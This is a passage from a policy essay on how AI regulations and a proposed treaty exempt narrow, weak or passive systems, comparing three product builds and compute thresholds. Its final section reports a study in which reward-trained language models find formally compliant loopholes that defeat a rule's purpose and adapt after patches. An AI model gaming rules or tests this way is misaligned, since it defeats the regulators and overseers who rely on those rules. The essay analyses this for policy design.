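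A maker could try to evade this rule by keeping the logs and never looking at them. The words "should have known" are meant to prevent that, but the rule also needs to set a minimum amount of review, such as a monthly check of a random sample.

| Design | Build A: fixed labels | Build B: chat window | Build C: weights on the employer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent stated purpose | Exempt | Doubtful if the text box counts | Exempt |
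| Duties on the model's developer | No extra duties for the maker | No extra duties for the maker | No extra duties for the maker |
| Tested limits | Probably exempt | Depends on model and prompt | Probably not exempt |
| Lapse after changes | Retest, probably passing | Retest, with a real risk of failing | Lapses if somebody retrains it |
| Narrow by construction | Not exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
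| Registration and audit | Exempt unless logs show misuse | Exempt until an audit finds regular ranking | Exempt, but hard to audit |

Legislators can combine these designs. For a hosted tool, they could require an off-task test, repeats of that test and occasional audits of the logs. Each would catch problems the others miss, since the test comes before anyone has used the product and the logs show what customers did afterwards. None of the three would find a bias in the underlying model, so duties on its developer would still be useful.

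### What proposals to halt advanced AI would spare

Proposals to restrict the most capable AI also contain exemptions for narrow systems, and a mistake in those exemptions could matter far more than an unfair ranking. Aguirre wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence unless developers can show that the systems are safe. Their makers would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even without fault, and every firm involved would be responsible. Aguirre would also cap training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP.

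Aguirre would spare a system from the stricter liability if it met any one of several conditions. Three of them concern what the system can do:

- A narrow system has "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks" for which its developer specifically designed and trained it.
- A weak system is, roughly, "below human expert level at the tasks for which it is intended".
- A passive system has very little ability to act without human control, "even under modest modification".

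Suppose a firm builds the job-application sorter on one of the most powerful models and sells it only for filing. The sorter doesn't meet the first condition on a plain reading, because nobody trained the model for that task. It probably isn't passive either, since someone could make it autonomous with a modest modification, by adding tools and a scaffold. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous.

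The definition of "weak" has a loophole. A firm could sell a highly capable general model solely for a task it does badly, and the model would count as weak because it performs below expert level at its intended task. To close the loophole, the liability rule should judge a model on the tasks it performs best, as Aguirre's separate scheme of risk tiers does.

An agency or accredited auditor would have to approve a provider's safety case, so the provider's own claim that its system is narrow would not be enough. Developers of small models would only have to give credible estimates of compute, below a limit of at most 10²⁶ FLOP for training. Build C's model, trained with 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would easily qualify even though it isn't narrow. Aguirre also suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

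*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training above 10²³ FLOP on existing models. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit abilities directly, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

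The three builds need no exemption from this treaty, however the products are labelled. Builds A and B only run existing models, which the treaty would still allow, and the fine-tuning for Build C takes about 40,000 times less compute than the approval threshold. But the permission to run existing models rests partly on a judgement from August 2025 that the models available then didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Developers have released much stronger models since, so that judgement would need revisiting before anyone signed the treaty.

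The case is harder when a firm wants to train a new general model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, and sell it only for medical diagnosis. The treaty's technical body could exempt "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities deemed safe". This list names fields of use and does not require an exempt model to lack other abilities. Officials who looked only at the planned product could approve a powerful general model because its first customers would be hospitals.

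The draft has some protection against this, because officials would decide on an exemption before training began, and the US and China could each veto it. Scher and colleagues also use a better test in their article on research, which permits application-specific work that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". If training exemptions had the same condition, the diagnosis model would not qualify unless its developer could show that it was narrow.

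Some developers could legitimately argue for broader training. Aguirre notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, yet a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough. Officials might therefore have to choose between a safer car and a model with fewer other abilities.

### Loopholes that AI can find

Firms may soon find ways round such clauses much faster. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) introduces 72 simulated environments for studying what it calls societal hacking. In these, a model trained by trial and reward can find strategies that "remain formally compliant, yet undermine the intended purpose" of the rules. Some of the rules were historical regulations with known loopholes, and a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rediscovered about 61 percent of those loopholes without being asked to look for them. When the researchers patched the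 rules, it adapted to the new wording.

According to Aguirre, the AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. If a model can find a workaround in an afternoon, small firms will be able to use tricks that once required expensive lawyers, and they may share them before an authority has opened its first case.

A simulation can't show how often this will happen. A real firm also has to worry about its reputation, and a real court may look past the wording, as the Federal Circuit did with Ford's rear seats. But that judgment came ten years after the first vans arrived, so relying on courts alone is too slow.

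Legislators can use the same kinds of model to find and close loopholes in a draft before they publish it. They can also let a regulator amend technical details quickly. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the head of the technical body could change compute thresholds immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

Some of the six designs are easier to game than others. A model can easily write a brochure, a contract and a set of instructions that satisfy a test of stated purpose, but better wording doesn't change what testers can get the product to do. A maker could still train its product to pass a test if it knew the questions, so assessors should keep them secret and change them often. Legislators could also add a general clause that denies the exemption to any arrangement whose main purpose is to get round its limits.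 But honest firms would then be less certain whether they qualified, and giving them that certainty is one reason to have an exemption.
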